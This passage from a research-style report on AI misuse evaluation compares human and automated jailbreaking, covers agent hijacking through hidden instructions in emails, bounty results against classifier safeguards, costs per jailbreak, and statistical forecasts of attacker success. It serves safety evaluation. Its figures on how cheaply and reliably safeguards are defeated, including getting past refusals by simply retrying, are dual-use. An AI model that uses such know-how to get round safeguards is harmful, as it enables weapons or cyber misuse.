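| Aguirre and colleagues | 157 novices and people with technical skills | September 2025 to January 2026 | On the easiest attack, AI raised completion by 18 points for novices and 5 for technical participants |

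The two biology trials suggest that answering questions well is very different from succeeding in a laboratory. METR (2026) notes that OpenAI's o3 had outperformed 94% of virology experts on troubleshooting questions in their own specialties. Participants in the laboratory trial could use models from the same period, made by three leading developers and running without safety classifiers, but they named YouTube as their most helpful resource.

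But the laboratory trial leaves open the possibility that AI helped. Only nine people completed the core tasks, four with AI and five without, so the result is compatible with anything from AI cutting the success rate to a quarter to AI raising it 2.6-fold. Hong and colleagues later combined all the tasks and estimated that AI made success on a typical task about 1.4 times as likely (95% credible interval 0.74 to 2.62). For 21 of the 22 intermediate steps, people with AI were also more likely to get that far, and some of them might have finished with more time.

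Participants who used more tokens were not clearly more successful at growing cells, the only task with enough successes to analyse. Many struggled to get accurate answers on a task involving DNA sequences. The models often suggested incorrect sequences and materials, and participants with AI requested the right materials about as often as those without it.

At full attendance, the trial's 153 participants would together spend almost 24,000 hours in the laboratory, compared with the 240 hours that Taylor and colleagues' investigators had in the main game.

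In the cyber trial, most of the differences were not statistically significant, and almost nobody completed the harder attacks. The models' safeguards may have reduced the benefit of AI. Half of the participants with AI encountered refusals, and 40% of those needed three or more follow-ups. An attacker using an open-weight model might therefore get more help than the participants did.

The finding was a poor guide to the risk by the time it was published in May, because the trial had finished in January and tested people working with 2025 models. In June 2026, RAND reported that AI agents available in April had made offensive cyber abilities much more widely accessible, even to people without special expertise. With these agents, an attacker could hand over much more of the work.

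### From novices to experts

Most of the recent trials leave out experts. Even the technical participants in the cyber trial represented lower-skilled attackers. *A Threshold Exceedance Framework for CBRN Uplift Evaluation in Frontier Language Models* (2026) lists a 2024 Anthropic trial with 30 experts, which found no significant uplift. That trial used Claude 3, so it provides little evidence about current models. A later trial in the same list found a 2.53-fold uplift with Claude Opus 4 and a 1.70-fold uplift with Claude Sonnet 4.

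Experts might gain less than novices because they already know much of what a model can teach them. This is consistent with the cyber trial, where novices who completed a challenge did so 2.2 times as fast with AI, compared with 1.4 times for technical participants, though these differences were not statistically significant. But experts can also recognise wrong answers, ask better questions and use partial solutions that would not help a beginner.

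AI can add more danger by helping an expert than by helping a novice, even if the expert's relative gain is smaller. If AI doubles a novice's chance of success from 0.1% to 0.2% and raises an expert's from 20% to 25%, the novice gains 0.1 percentage points and the expert gains 5. There are far more novices than experts, so the total risk also depends on how many people in each group would attempt an attack.

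A trial of novices can therefore help a developer decide whether a model would let beginners make a known weapon, but not whether it would help a specialist create a new one, which is part of OpenAI's "Critical" threshold. To test that, the developer would need to give experts, who are harder to recruit, problems that they can't already solve. Feedback from a few specialists would be cheaper, but without a comparison group it wouldn't show how well they would have done without the model.

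### Open weights and the attacker's alternatives

Open weights let an attacker retrain a model and repeat attempts freely, though the attacker may not need to remove any safeguards. The Next Web's *Open-weight AI caught the frontier on capability. On safety, it didn’t* describes an evaluation by the non-profit SaferAI in which GLM-5.2, a Chinese open-weight model, refused none of the offensive cyber or dual-use biology tasks. AISI tested another Chinese model, DeepSeek V4-Pro, and got past its occasional refusals simply by trying again.

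Open-weight models are still behind the best closed ones, but only by months. AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* (July 2026) compares open-weight models with earlier closed ones on 70 short tasks and on simulated networks. GLM-5.2 performed about as well as closed models released 4 to 7 months before it, whereas in 2025 AISI had measured a gap of 6 to 10 months. Barry's *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber* (October 2026) uses an index from the research group Epoch AI and reports a lag of 6 to 7 months for GLM-5.3, the successor to GLM-5.2.

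Open-weight models trail the frontier by less in general ability than in hacking. Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* gives an average general lag of four months as of May 2026. *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (Raschka, 2026) puts the lag at 93 days for the Chinese model Kimi K3.1 Pro on 3 December and 177 days for Amazon's Ergo. A general score could therefore make an open-weight model seem closer to the frontier in hacking than it is.

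If time horizons on cyber tasks double every 4.7 months, as AISI had earlier estimated, the best closed models can handle tasks about 1.8 to 2.8 times as long as open-weight models that lag them by 4 to 7 months. A determined attacker might narrow this gap, because AISI made no special effort to elicit more from the open-weight models. OpenAI's experience with gpt-oss suggests that retraining alone may not close it.

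Open-weight models can also be much cheaper to run. AISI estimated that a 100-million-token attempt on a simulated network cost about $85 with Claude Opus 4.6, $46 with GLM-5.2 and $1.19 with DeepSeek V4-Pro. An amateur with $1,000 could make 11 attempts with Opus, 21 with GLM or 840 with DeepSeek. DeepSeek got less far into the network, so the extra attempts would help only if it could sometimes get past the steps where it usually failed. Epoch AI found that the open-weight model GLM-5.3 could already turn published fixes for the Firefox browser into working attacks before users received the update, at roughly $1,000 each.

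A developer of a closed model can use the lag between closed and open-weight models to judge how much protection its safeguards add. If a red team needs 500 hours to find a jailbreak, many attackers might prefer a slightly weaker open-weight model or wait six months for a better one. The safeguards still matter during those months, because defenders with access to the closed model can find and fix weaknesses before attackers find them.

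A developer releasing weights has to test for anyone who might retrain the model at any time after release. OpenAI also compared gpt-oss with other open-weight models, because a release adds little danger if attackers already have something as good. It had not retrained those other models, so it probably underestimated what attackers could already do with them. Wallace and colleagues also warn against relying on such comparisons alone. If every new model is only slightly more capable than the last, each release can look acceptable while open-weight models as a whole become dangerous.

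## What human and automated attackers find for the same effort

Attackers who want to misuse a closed model usually have to find a jailbreak or copy someone else's. Both attackers and red teams can search by hand, run a program that writes and tests prompts, or combine the two. Studies differ on whether people or programs find more, mainly because the two sides had different amounts of time, information and practice.

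### Why success rates are hard to compare

A single contest can produce several different success rates. *Security Challenges in AI Agent Deployment* (2025) describes a month-long competition run by the security company Gray Swan AI, in which almost 2,000 people attacked 22 models working as agents. They made about 1.8 million attempts and succeeded more than 62,000 times, or about 3.4% of the time. The published success rate is 12.7% because it is measured per user session, and a session can include many attempts. Attackers also got every model to produce every forbidden behaviour at least once, so the rate by behaviour is 100%.

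Success also depends on whether the attacker adapts to the defence. *The Attacker Moves Second* (Nasr, Carlini and colleagues, 2025) tested 12 published defences against jailbreaks and agent hijacking. In agent hijacking, an attacker hides instructions in something an agent reads, such as an email, to make it do something its user never asked for. Against one model trained to resist this, a fixed attack from a standard benchmark worked 5% of the time, while an automated search that learned from the model's responses worked 96% of the time.

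The same attacks can succeed often on one model and rarely on another. *ContextualJailbreak* (Rodríguez Béjar, Braghin and colleagues, 2026) took 40 attacks that had worked on an open-weight model and ran them unchanged on five commercial models. The attacks succeeded 90% of the time on GPT-4o mini, 70% on both GPT-5 and Gemini 3 Flash, 17.5% on Claude Opus 4.7 and 15% on Claude Sonnet 4.6.

Most automated tests use another model to judge whether an attack worked, and the judge can be wrong. *AgenticRed* (Yuan, Nöther and colleagues, 2026) compared its judge with the majority vote of human reviewers. The two agreed 88.5% of the time, but the judge marked as successes a quarter of the attempts that the reviewers considered failures. An automated attacker that keeps trying until the judge reports a success makes this problem worse, because at that error rate ten independent failures would produce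 at least one false success about 94% of the time (1 − 0.75¹⁰). Nasr and colleagues checked all their successful attacks by hand for this reason.

Automated attackers may also receive information that an outsider would lack. When Nasr and colleagues used their search to attack separate filters, it had access to each filter's confidence that a prompt was malicious. This would help an attacker tell whether a failed attempt had come close.

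An average success rate can mislead even within one contest. Nasr and colleagues also had people attack six models with and without a filter called PromptGuard. For five of the six, a larger share of submissions succeeded with the filter than without it. This is probably because different people attempted the two versions, or because they put different amounts of work into them, rather than because the filter helped the attackers.

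A working jailbreak can also leave the attacker with a less capable model. Cunningham, Wei and colleagues (2026), in *Constitutional Classifiers++*, gave Claude Opus 4 difficult science questions, and it answered 74.2% correctly. Its score fell to 49% with one jailbreak and to 32.3% with another. A red team that counted both as full successes would overstate what the attacker gained.

### People and programs against the same defences

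Li, Han and colleagues (2024), in *LLM Defenses Are Not Robust to Multi-Turn Human Jailbreaks Yet*, ran an early comparison that tested four defences on a small open-weight model. Nasr and colleagues held a contest with more than 500 participants and $20,000 in prizes, then ran an automated search on 29 of the same scenarios. Mulla, Dawson and colleagues (2025), in *The Automation Advantage in AI Red Teaming*, analysed 400 days of activity on Crucible, a site where 1,674 users tried to break 30 protected systems. Dreadnode, which runs Crucible, also makes red-teaming tools. Rodríguez Béjar and colleagues compared their own automated search with existing human-written jailbreaks.

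| Study | Human side | Automated side | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Li and colleagues | Up to three experienced red-teamers per request, with 30 minutes each | Six existing methods, with a success for any one counting | People succeeded on 19.6 to 65.4 percentage points more of the requests |
| Nasr and colleagues | All contestants, with a success for any one counting | One search per scenario, with up to 800 queries | People broke all 29 scenarios and the search broke 69% |
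| Mulla and colleagues | Users who worked by hand | Users who ran scripts for at least some of their attempts | Users solved 47.6% of the challenges they tried by hand and 69.5% with automation |
| Rodríguez Béjar and colleagues | Existing jailbreaks written by people | A search that developed new attacks for the target | The existing jailbreaks worked on 8% of requests and the search on 90% |

The people in Li and colleagues' study could hold a conversation with the model, while the automated methods had to succeed with a single message. About 92% of the people's successes took more than one message, so much of their advantage may have come from being able to send several. Li and colleagues urge caution about the comparison, but their results showed that the automated tests of the time were a poor guide to what people could do. One defence failed on 70.4% of requests when people attacked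 it, although its developers had reported no successful automated attacks.

Successful jailbreaks in that study took 12.6 to 17.3 minutes on average, depending on the defence, excluding the time people spent on failures. In another test, Li and colleagues' red-teamers tried to recover biological knowledge from a model that had undergone unlearning. They spent 240 hours on 43 questions, or about 5.6 hours per question, although the average successful submission took only 20.5 minutes.

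Nasr and colleagues gave automated attacks a better chance by adapting them to each of 12 defences. The attacks succeeded more than 90% of the time against most of the defences, whereas the original papers had reported success rates close to zero for the majority of the 12. The original tests had mostly used fixed attacks or programs with small compute budgets, so their low success rates were poor evidence that the defences worked.

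Together, the human contestants broke every scenario, but a scenario counted as broken if any contestant succeeded, and hundreds of people might have tried it. The automated search had only one run. Among the three people who attempted all 29 scenarios, the best broke 75% and the other two did worse than the search. Against these defences, a single automated run was therefore roughly as good as one strong contestant.

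The automated search might have done better with the same number of queries divided among several runs, because its results varied widely from run to run and it usually stopped improving after 100 to 200 queries. People also used their queries more efficiently when counted as a group, though an automated query takes far less labour than one a person writes.

The evidence for automation from Crucible is weaker than the difference of 22 percentage points suggests. Users decided when to write a script, and those who could may have been more skilled. How Mulla and colleagues classified sessions may also have exaggerated the difference. Their initial rules labelled sessions with more than 1,000 requests as automated and those with ten or fewer as manual, so someone who gave up quickly was more likely to count as working by hand.

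Persistence mattered on the site. Only 1.97% of individual attempts succeeded, but users eventually solved 48.8% of the challenges they tried. Users made 55,201 attempts at the hardest challenge, and 14 users solved it. A single user made 37,698 attempts across the site, about 18% of the total.

Mulla and colleagues report an average of 472.5 attempts per automated session and eight per manual one. The first figure can't be right if there were 868 automated sessions, as they also report, because those sessions would then contain about 410,000 attempts, nearly twice the number in the whole data set. Their other totals imply an average closer to 72, still nine times the manual figure.

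When users solved a challenge by hand, they took a median of 1.5 minutes, compared with 11.6 minutes with automation. But the automated solutions came disproportionately from harder challenges, because someone who can solve an easy one in two minutes has no reason to write a script. The medians therefore don't show that people are faster at the same task.

Rodríguez Béjar and colleagues effectively compared new attacks with old ones. The people who wrote the existing jailbreaks never saw the target, so they couldn't adjust their work to it. A hand-designed conversational method that could respond to the target succeeded on 56% of requests. Much of the difference between 8% and 90% may therefore come from adaptation, which people can also do.

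Yuan and colleagues also automated the design of the attacking system, by having GPT-5 propose and improve complete systems. These systems succeeded on 96% to 100% of requests against three small open-weight models, compared with 4% to 88% for earlier methods, and on 100% against GPT-5.1. The exact percentages are doubtful because the judge counted some failed attacks as successes, but the improvement over earlier methods on the same models is large.

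In these studies, whether an attacker adapts to the target seems to matter more than whether the attacker is a person or a program. None of the studies gave human and automated attackers the same amount of money, so they can't show which is better value.

### What contests and bounties yield

The Gray Swan contest offered $171,800 in prizes, or about $2.80 for each successful attack. An attacker would pay far more for the same work. The prizes averaged about $86 per participant for a month-long event, and contestants will accept a chance at a prize where employees would expect wages. The contest also counted many separate successes against the same weaknesses.

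Attackers in that contest succeeded in 27.1% of sessions when they hid instructions in outside material, compared with 5.7% when they addressed the agent directly. The organisers found little consistent relationship between how capable a model was and how well it resisted attack, so a developer can't assume that a more capable model will need a larger red-team budget to break.

Anthropic has offered bounties for jailbreaking models protected by classifiers, which are much harder targets. *Constitutional Classifiers* (Sharma, Tong and colleagues, 2025) describes the first bounty, for which Anthropic invited 405 people, including experienced red-teamers. It offered up to $15,000 for a universal jailbreak that got the model to answer ten questions about chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. No one got answers to all ten that were at least half as detailed as an unprotected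 model's.

Sharma and colleagues estimated from usage logs that participants spent 4,720 hours on the task, with a 90% confidence interval of 3,242 to 7,417. At an assumed wage of $50 an hour, that work would cost about $236,000. But the total doesn't show how long any one person kept trying. If all 405 people had taken part, they would have averaged less than 12 hours each, and some jailbreaks take longer than that to find.

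Cunningham and colleagues later tested four classifier systems through similar bounties, with eight questions instead of ten. They counted a jailbreak as high-risk if it answered more than five of the questions in at least half the detail an unprotected model gave, and as universal if it answered all eight in that much detail.

| System | Attempts | High-risk jailbreaks | High-risk jailbreaks per million attempts | Time to discovery |
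|---|---|---|---|---|
| Last-generation | 695,000 | 13 | 18.7 | 27 hours on average for the four universal ones |
| Exchange classifier | 226,000 | 2 | 8.9 | 100 hours for the one universal one |
| Two-stage | 569,000 | 5 | 8.8 | 33 hours on average for the high-risk ones |
| Production | 198,000 | 1 | 5.1 | 30 hours |

People found four universal jailbreaks for the last-generation system, even though it used the same general design as the prototype in the first bounty. The prototype may have resisted jailbreaks better partly because it refused many more legitimate requests.

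The production system had the lowest rate, but one success is weak evidence that it was harder to break. If it had been as easy to break as the last-generation system, 198,000 attempts would have produced 3.7 high-risk jailbreaks on average, with a 12% chance of one or none. The systems also protected different models, and Anthropic changed the questions and payments between some of the tests.

Participants spent an estimated 1,736 hours in total attacking the production system, while the person who found the high-risk jailbreak took 30 hours. Both figures are reasonable measures of the effort needed to find it, since one counts the whole group's work for a single success and the other counts the time a particularly skilled or lucky attacker needed. A developer that published only one of them could make the same system appear almost 60 times stronger or weaker.

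Participants in these bounties averaged about 114 attempts per hour on the production system, nearly two a minute. This suggests that at least some of them used scripts, so the bounties probably didn't test human effort alone either.

No one in the bounty found a universal jailbreak for the two-stage system, but outside experts did, using automated tools and substantial effort. A contest attracts many people with varied skills but can miss an attack that requires a specialist team with its own software.

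The number of attempts per success in these exercises ranged from about 29 in the Gray Swan contest and 51 on Crucible to 198,000 for Anthropic's production system. Most of the difference comes from the targets and what counted as a success. Getting an agent to violate a policy once is much easier than getting detailed answers to most of a set of questions about weapons.

### Expert time and the price of a jailbreak

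In AISI's tests, the expert time needed to jailbreak a model rose 40-fold, from minutes to several hours, according to the UK government's *Inaugural report pioneered by AI Security Institute gives clearest picture yet*, published in December 2025. AISI still found a way around the safeguards of every system it tested. Several hours is a short time for a state or a criminal group, and an amateur with the right skills could find that time in a weekend.

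These figures aren't directly comparable with Anthropic's. The bounty participants who found universal jailbreaks reported spending an average of 27 hours on one system and 100 on another. AISI's red-teamers specialise in this work and attacked different models with different harmful requests. Having the same team repeat the same test over time gives a more informative comparison, as long as the team's improvement doesn't hide some of the model's improvement.

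Automation has since made hours a less reliable measure of effort. In February 2026 AISI introduced an automated technique that generates universal jailbreaks against the best-defended systems. If an expert spends two hours setting up a program that then searches for two days, the attack takes two hours of labour, 50 hours of elapsed time and some amount of compute. A report that gives only one of these figures would make it hard to judge who could repeat the attack.

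FAR.AI's *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard* (2026) reports what an attacker would have to spend to jailbreak four leading models reliably enough to get help with chemical, biological or cyber attacks. In July 2026, jailbreaking Grok 4.5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro cost less than $300 each. Claude Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol withstood the testing, so their results are only lower bounds on the cost of a jailbreak. FAR.AI tested all four models under identical conditions, so the differences between them are easier to interpret than differences between separate studies.

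An amateur with OC1's $1,000 budget could jailbreak either of the weaker models three times. A developer can also use dollar figures to compare the cost of a jailbreak with the cost of an attacker's alternatives, such as running an open-weight model with few safeguards.

### More attempts and stronger attackers

In January 2025, the U.S. AI Safety Institute and its UK counterpart tested how much effort matters in agent hijacking. They attacked an agent running on Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet in AgentDojo, a set of simulated tasks that Nasr and colleagues later used. The strongest existing attack worked 11% of the time. The red-teamers then developed new attacks for that model, and the best of them worked 81% of the time.

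The institutes also repeated attacks 25 times, which raised the average success rate from 57% to 80%. If every attempt at every task had an independent 57% chance of success, at least one of the 25 would almost always have succeeded. The rate probably stopped at 80% because the attack failed on some tasks however often the testers tried it, and they would need a different attack for those.

Attackers need far fewer attempts when they can reuse attacks that others have found. The organisers of the Gray Swan contest selected 4,700 of the best attacks and ran them on 19 models, including some that hadn't been in the contest. A single query produced a violation for 20% to 60% of the forbidden behaviours, depending on the model. With ten queries, the rate approached 100% for most models. These query counts don't include the 1.8 million attempts that contestants had already made.

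*Budgeted Attack Scheduling for LLM Red-Teaming* (2026) examines how to use a budget of at most five attempts per harmful request, drawing on a library of 30 existing attacks. The simplest method tries the attacks in order of their past success. A more elaborate one also has a language model consider which attacks suit the request and the target. These were the results on GPT-5.2:

| Attempts allowed | Success when ordered by past results | Success when a language model helped choose |
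|---|---|---|
| 1 | 36% | 39% |
| 3 | 69% | 74% |
| 5 | 77% | 79% |

Allowing five attempts instead of one raised success by about 40 points, while the better order added two to five. Choosing carefully helped more when GPT-5.2 had an extra defence, because past results on undefended models were a poorer guide. The language model's help raised first-attempt success by 19 points against one such defence. Against another, it added only two points on the first attempt but nine after five.

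Attackers needed almost no search to break some models. The first attack succeeded against DeepSeek V4-Pro on 92% of requests, and one of the first five succeeded on 99%. The attacks used an average of 1,366 tokens per request, which costs less than one cent at the $5 per million tokens assumed in earlier examples.

An automated attacker's success also depends on the model that writes the attacks. In *Capability-Based Scaling Trends for LLM-Based Red-Teaming*, Panfilov, Kassianik and colleagues (2025) tested more than 600 pairs of attacking and target models. More capable models were better attackers, but success dropped sharply once the target was more capable than the attacker. The researchers used this pattern to predict how often attacks would succeed, based on the difference in capability between attacker and target.

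If a developer reuses the same automated red team every year while the target model improves, attacks may succeed less often even when the safeguards are no better. The developer could avoid this by updating the attacking model whenever it updates the target, and by running both the old and new attackers once to see how much of the change in success rate comes from the new attacker. For the world's most capable model, the developer may again have to rely on human experts.

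### Dividing the work between people and programs

A mixed team should usually start with automation and finish with people. Running a library of known attacks costs very little, and the team can order them by past success and allow several attempts at each request. If an attack works, the developer can fix the weakness before paying experts to rediscover it. The team can then run an adaptive search several times from different starting points, ending each run when it no longer makes progress.

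People should take over where the programs fail. In Nasr and colleagues' comparison, the search failed to break about nine of the 29 scenarios, and contestants broke all of them. Mulla and colleagues recommend having people devise new attacks and programs test many variations of each, which would suit this middle stage. The team should also try any attack that works on a well-defended model against the developer's other models, because attacks that succeeded against robust models in the Gray Swan contest tended to work on weaker ones too.

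The last hours should go to experts attacking the defenses that still hold and to people checking the reported successes. *Effective Automation to Support the Human Infrastructure in AI Red Teaming* (2025) argues that automation should complement human judgement, partly because red teams have no standard definition of success. If an automated judge reports 100 successful attacks and a quarter are false, the developer could spend weeks fixing weaknesses that don't exist. Reviewers should also check a sample of the failures, because the judge may have missed some successes.

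Automation also changes which attackers count as well resourced. A program that can test hundreds of prompts without supervision replaces some of the people who separate a criminal group from an amateur on RAND's scale. *Redefining AI Red Teaming in the Agentic Era* (Dheekonda, Pearce and Landers, 2026) describes a Dreadnode agent that plans and runs attacks from a goal written in ordinary language. The paper reports that the agent reduces weeks of work to hours, and that about 85% of its attacks on Meta's Llama Scout succeeded without any human-written code. Dreadnode was testing its own product on a 2025 model, so this is weak evidence about the best-defended systems, but it suggests that attackers of weaker models no longer need to know how to program.

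Strong safeguards still favour attackers with more resources. If the pattern Panfilov and colleagues found holds, someone who can only use an open-weight model to write attacks may be at a disadvantage against a more capable target. Commercial models could make up for that disadvantage when they comply with the request. Nasr and colleagues used Gemini 2.5 Pro to write their attacks, and Yuan and colleagues used GPT-5 to design theirs.

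An attacker on a public service would also have to avoid account bans while sending huge numbers of suspicious requests. Participants in Anthropic's last bounty made about 198,000 attempts and found one high-risk jailbreak. A criminal group could spread that many attempts across thousands of purchased accounts, while an amateur might lose access after a few dozen attempts. A threat profile for jailbreaking should therefore specify the attacker's staff and money, which model they can use to write attacks, and how many queries they can make before the developer stops them.

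## Estimating what a larger attacker would achieve

A red team that can make only 300 attempts may have to judge the risk from an attacker who can make 5,000. If attempts are independent and each has the same chance *p* of success, the chance that at least one of *n* succeeds is *P* = 1 − (1 − *p*)ⁿ. If *p* is 0.5%, *P* is 4.9% for ten attempts and 99.3% for a thousand.

### Why the average is not enough

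The formula can be very inaccurate when some harmful requests are more likely than others to get past the safeguards. The table shows three invented sets of requests with the same average chance of success, 0.5% per attempt. In the first set, every request has that chance. In the second, the chances are spread evenly between 0 and 1%. In the third, the concentrated set, one request in twenty succeeds 10% of the time and the others never succeed.

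| Attempts per request | Broken, if all have the same chance | Broken, if chances are spread evenly | Broken, if weakness is concentrated |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.5% | 0.5% | 0.5% |
| 10 | 4.9% | 4.9% | 3.3% |
| 100 | 39.4% | 36.9% | 5.0% |
| 1,000 | 99.3% | 90.0% | 5.0% |
| 10,000 | Almost 100% | 99.0% | 5.0% |

After ten attempts per request, the attacker has broken a similar share of both sets. After 1,000, the attacker has broken nearly every request in the set where all have the same chance of success, but only one in twenty in the set where success is concentrated in a few weak requests. Testers can often tell these cases apart by counting successes for each request. With 100 attempts per request, the concentrated set would produce about ten successes on each weak request and none on the others. If all requests had the same chance, about nine in ten would have at most one success.

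A limit of 5% would stop most attackers who need one particular answer, but not someone who would be satisfied with any of them.

### What 300 clean attempts rule out

When all *n* attempts fail, the 95% upper bound on *p* is about 3/*n*, a shortcut statisticians call the rule of three. The bound is the value of *p* at which all *n* attempts would fail only 5% of the time, so (1 − *p*)ⁿ = 0.05. The natural logarithm of 0.05 is about −3, which gives the 3 in 3/*n*. If 300 attempts all fail, the bound is about 1%.

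A 1% chance per attempt is small for a tester but enormous for an attacker with thousands of attempts:

| True chance per attempt | Chance that 300 attempts all fail | Chance that 5,000 attempts include a success |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | 4.9% | Over 99.99% |
| 0.1% | 74% | 99.3% |
| 0.01% | 97% | 39% |
| 0.001% | 99.7% | 4.9% |

In the last three rows, it would be unsurprising for all 300 test attempts to fail, even though the attacker's chance of success ranges from about 5% to over 99%. To show with 95% confidence that an attacker has no more than a 5% chance of success, a tester would need to make about 58 times as many attempts as the attacker can, and all of them would have to fail. For an attacker who can make 5,000 attempts, that is roughly 292,000 failed attempts.

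The bound also depends on how the team spread its attempts. If it tried 300 randomly chosen requests once each, the 1% bound applies to the average success rate across all such requests, so one request in a hundred could still succeed for an attacker every time.

### Extending a power law

Since testers can rarely outspend an attacker 58 to one, researchers have looked for patterns that would let them extend a small test. Hughes, Price and colleagues (2024), in *Best-of-N Jailbreaking*, studied an attack that submits random variations of a request until one works or the attacker has made *N* attempts. They ran it on 159 harmful requests and measured the attack success rate (ASR), here the share of requests on which at least one attempt worked. For most models, the results fitted a power law:

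−log(ASR) = *aN*⁻ᵇ

To estimate the constants *a* and *b*, a tester plots the logarithm of −log(ASR) against the logarithm of *N* and fits a straight line, then extends the line to larger *N*. Suppose an attack succeeds on 20% of requests within 100 attempts and 40% within 1,000. With natural logarithms, −log(ASR) falls from 1.61 to 0.92, a factor of 0.57. Another tenfold increase in attempts would multiply it by 0.57 again, giving 0.52, or a success rate of 59%. At 100,000 attempts the forecast would be 74%.

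Hughes and colleagues used 1,000 attempts per request to forecast the attack's success rate after 10,000 attempts for text and 7,200 for images and audio. The average errors were 4.4 percentage points for text, 6.3 for images and 2.5 for audio. The forecasts were consistently too low where the attack eventually succeeded on a large share of requests, which is more dangerous for a developer than forecasts that are too high.

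Mistakes by the automated judge also distorted some curves. Once the judge reported a success on a request, the attack made no more attempts on it. If people later rejected that success, the request counted as unbroken even though the attack had not used all its attempts. Some models therefore seemed to reach a limit that may not exist.

The power law is surprising at first, because the chance that every attempt at a single request fails should shrink exponentially with the number of attempts, which is much faster than a power law. Schaeffer, Kazdan and colleagues (2025), in *How Do Large Language Monkeys Get Their Power (Laws)?*, confirmed this exponential fall in the same jailbreak data and showed that the power law comes from differences between requests. Easy requests succeed early, so the ones that remain are increasingly hard and overall progress slows.

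They also proved which differences produce a power law. For large *N*, the exponent is *b* if the number of requests with a very small chance *p* of breaking is proportional to *p*ᵇ⁻¹. In the evenly spread set above, this number is constant for *p* near zero, so *b* is 1, and going from 1,000 to 10,000 attempts cut the unbroken share tenfold, from 10% to 1%. The far end of the curve depends on requests that almost never break, and a small test gives the least information about them. Llama 3 8B had too few such requests to produce a power law, so success against it rose faster than a power law would predict.

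### Estimating how much requests vary

*Efficient Prediction of pass@k Scaling in Large Language Models* (Kazdan, Sullivan and colleagues, 2025) gives several reasons to distrust a straight line fitted to the overall success rate. The points used to fit the line all come from the same attempts, so they are not independent, and some are much noisier than others. A small test may also include too few attempts for the power law to apply. In the paper's experiments, straight-line forecasts often predicted success rates above 100%.

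They recommend using the attempts and successes on each target to estimate how the chance of success varies across targets, then using that distribution to calculate what a larger budget would achieve. They also use more of the test budget on hard targets. Whether attempts on a target succeed 25% or 75% of the time hardly affects a forecast for 1,000 attempts, since at least one would almost certainly succeed either way. On coding, mathematics and jailbreak data, their forecasts were more accurate than those from the older methods.

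Feng, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Statistical Estimation of Adversarial Risk in Large Language Models under Best-of-N Sampling*, developed a similar method for jailbreaks. They assume that the chances follow a Beta distribution, a flexible family of curves between 0 and 1. One of its parameters, *α*, determines how quickly the unbroken share shrinks as the budget grows from *n* attempts to *N*:

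unbroken share after *N* = unbroken share after *n* × (*n*/*N*)ᵅ

If 40% of requests survive 100 attempts and *α* is 0.3, about 20% should survive 1,000 and 10% should survive 10,000.

Feng and colleagues tested the method with three kinds of attack, two models and two automated judges. Using 100 attempts per request, they predicted the success rate at 1,000 attempts with an average error of 1.66 percentage points. The average error was 12.04 points when they put each request's observed success rate into 1 − (1 − *p*)ⁿ, which predicts no chance of success for any request on which all 100 attempts failed. The better method still underestimated one success rate by about 6 points.

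Cutting the test set from 159 requests to 80 raised the average error only from 1.7 to 2.1 points, and cutting it to 40 raised it to 2.9. This suggests that a team with little money could test fewer requests more thoroughly, if those requests are representative of the rest.

The method can also estimate how many attempts an attacker needs. In one case, Feng and colleagues predicted that breaking 95% of requests would take 466 attempts per request, and it took 484. In another, they predicted 382 but it took only 320, so a developer relying on the forecast would have thought the model somewhat safer than it was.

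Their results also show why a red team shouldn't choose an attack by its success on the first attempt. Against GPT-4.1-mini, one attack was less successful than another at first but more successful by the fifteenth attempt, so a team imitating an attacker with a thousand tries would choose a different attack from a team imitating an attacker with only one.

### Disagreement about the shape of the curve

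A forecast can fit a small test well and still fail at larger budgets if its curve has the wrong shape. Halder, Banerjee and Pehlevan (2026), in *Jailbreak Scaling Laws for Large Language Models*, found that a stronger kind of attack could change the curve's shape. On a small Llama model, the share of requests still unbroken began to fall exponentially, but on a more capable GPT model the curve stayed close to a power law. Their explanation is that a sufficiently strong attack gives even the safest requests some minimum chance of breaking, so none stays unbroken for long.

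Biroli's *Escaping Alignment* (2026) disputes both the fixed power law and this explanation. In Biroli's data, the exponent rose steadily with the number of attempts. The apparent switch to an exponential could result from using too few requests. Once an attack has broken nearly all of a set of 400 requests, the rest of the curve depends on the single hardest one, and the curve for any single request is exponential.

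Biroli's alternative has five parameters, which describe how hard requests are to break, how much they respond to variations in the prompt, and how these properties vary. It predicted the share of requests still unbroken after 10,000 variations to within a factor of about 1.2 on two small Qwen models, when fitted to 100 variations of each request. Feng and colleagues' approach was off by factors of about 1.7 and 2 on the same models.

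However, to make this forecast, Biroli collected 300 answers to each of the 100 variations, or 30,000 answers per request, which is three times as many as in the run being predicted. The absolute success rates are also doubtful. When people checked a sample for one model, they considered only 14% of the answers flagged by the main automated judge to be harmful, compared with 79% of those flagged by a stricter judge. The forecasts remained accurate with the stricter judge, so there is better evidence for the shape of the curve than for the absolute success rates.

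Success may instead level off. *Systematic Scaling Analysis of Jailbreak Attacks in Large Language Models* proposes a "saturating exponential" for four kinds of attack, in which success rises with the attacker's compute and then approaches a ceiling. The concentrated set above behaves this way, with a ceiling of 5%. Under a power law, success would continue toward 100%. A developer who chose the wrong curve could therefore greatly overestimate or underestimate a wealthy attacker's success, and might not be able to tell which curve was right from the first few hundred attempts.

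These methods all estimate what an agent would achieve over repeated attempts, not in one long attempt with more tokens. In long attempts, AISI found that success on its cyber tasks rose roughly with the logarithm of the token budget. AISI lists predicting such results from runs that use fewer tokens as an open question and is developing methods to do it.

### Forecasting the most dangerous query

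An attacker with a larger budget can also try more different queries, one of which may work far better than any in the test. *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors* (Jones, Tong and colleagues, 2025), a study led by Anthropic researchers, presents a way to estimate how effective the best of many queries will be. It relies on each query's elicitation probability, the chance that one answer to that query shows the harmful behaviour. A query that has failed every time so far may still have a small chance of working.

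The forecast has five steps:

1. Write a sample of queries, for example 1,000.
2. Estimate the elicitation probability *p* of each one, either by collecting many answers or by reading off the probability that the model gives to a particular harmful answer.
3. Convert each probability into a score, −log(−log *p*).
4. Take the ten highest scores and plot them against the logarithm of their rarity, from the top 1 in 100 queries to the top 1 in 1,000.
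5. Fit a straight line and extend it to the rarity of interest, such as 1 in 100,000.

The method is based on extreme value theory, the branch of statistics that deals with the largest values in a sample. Under fairly general conditions, these values follow one of three patterns. Jones and colleagues assume the one that produces a straight line here.

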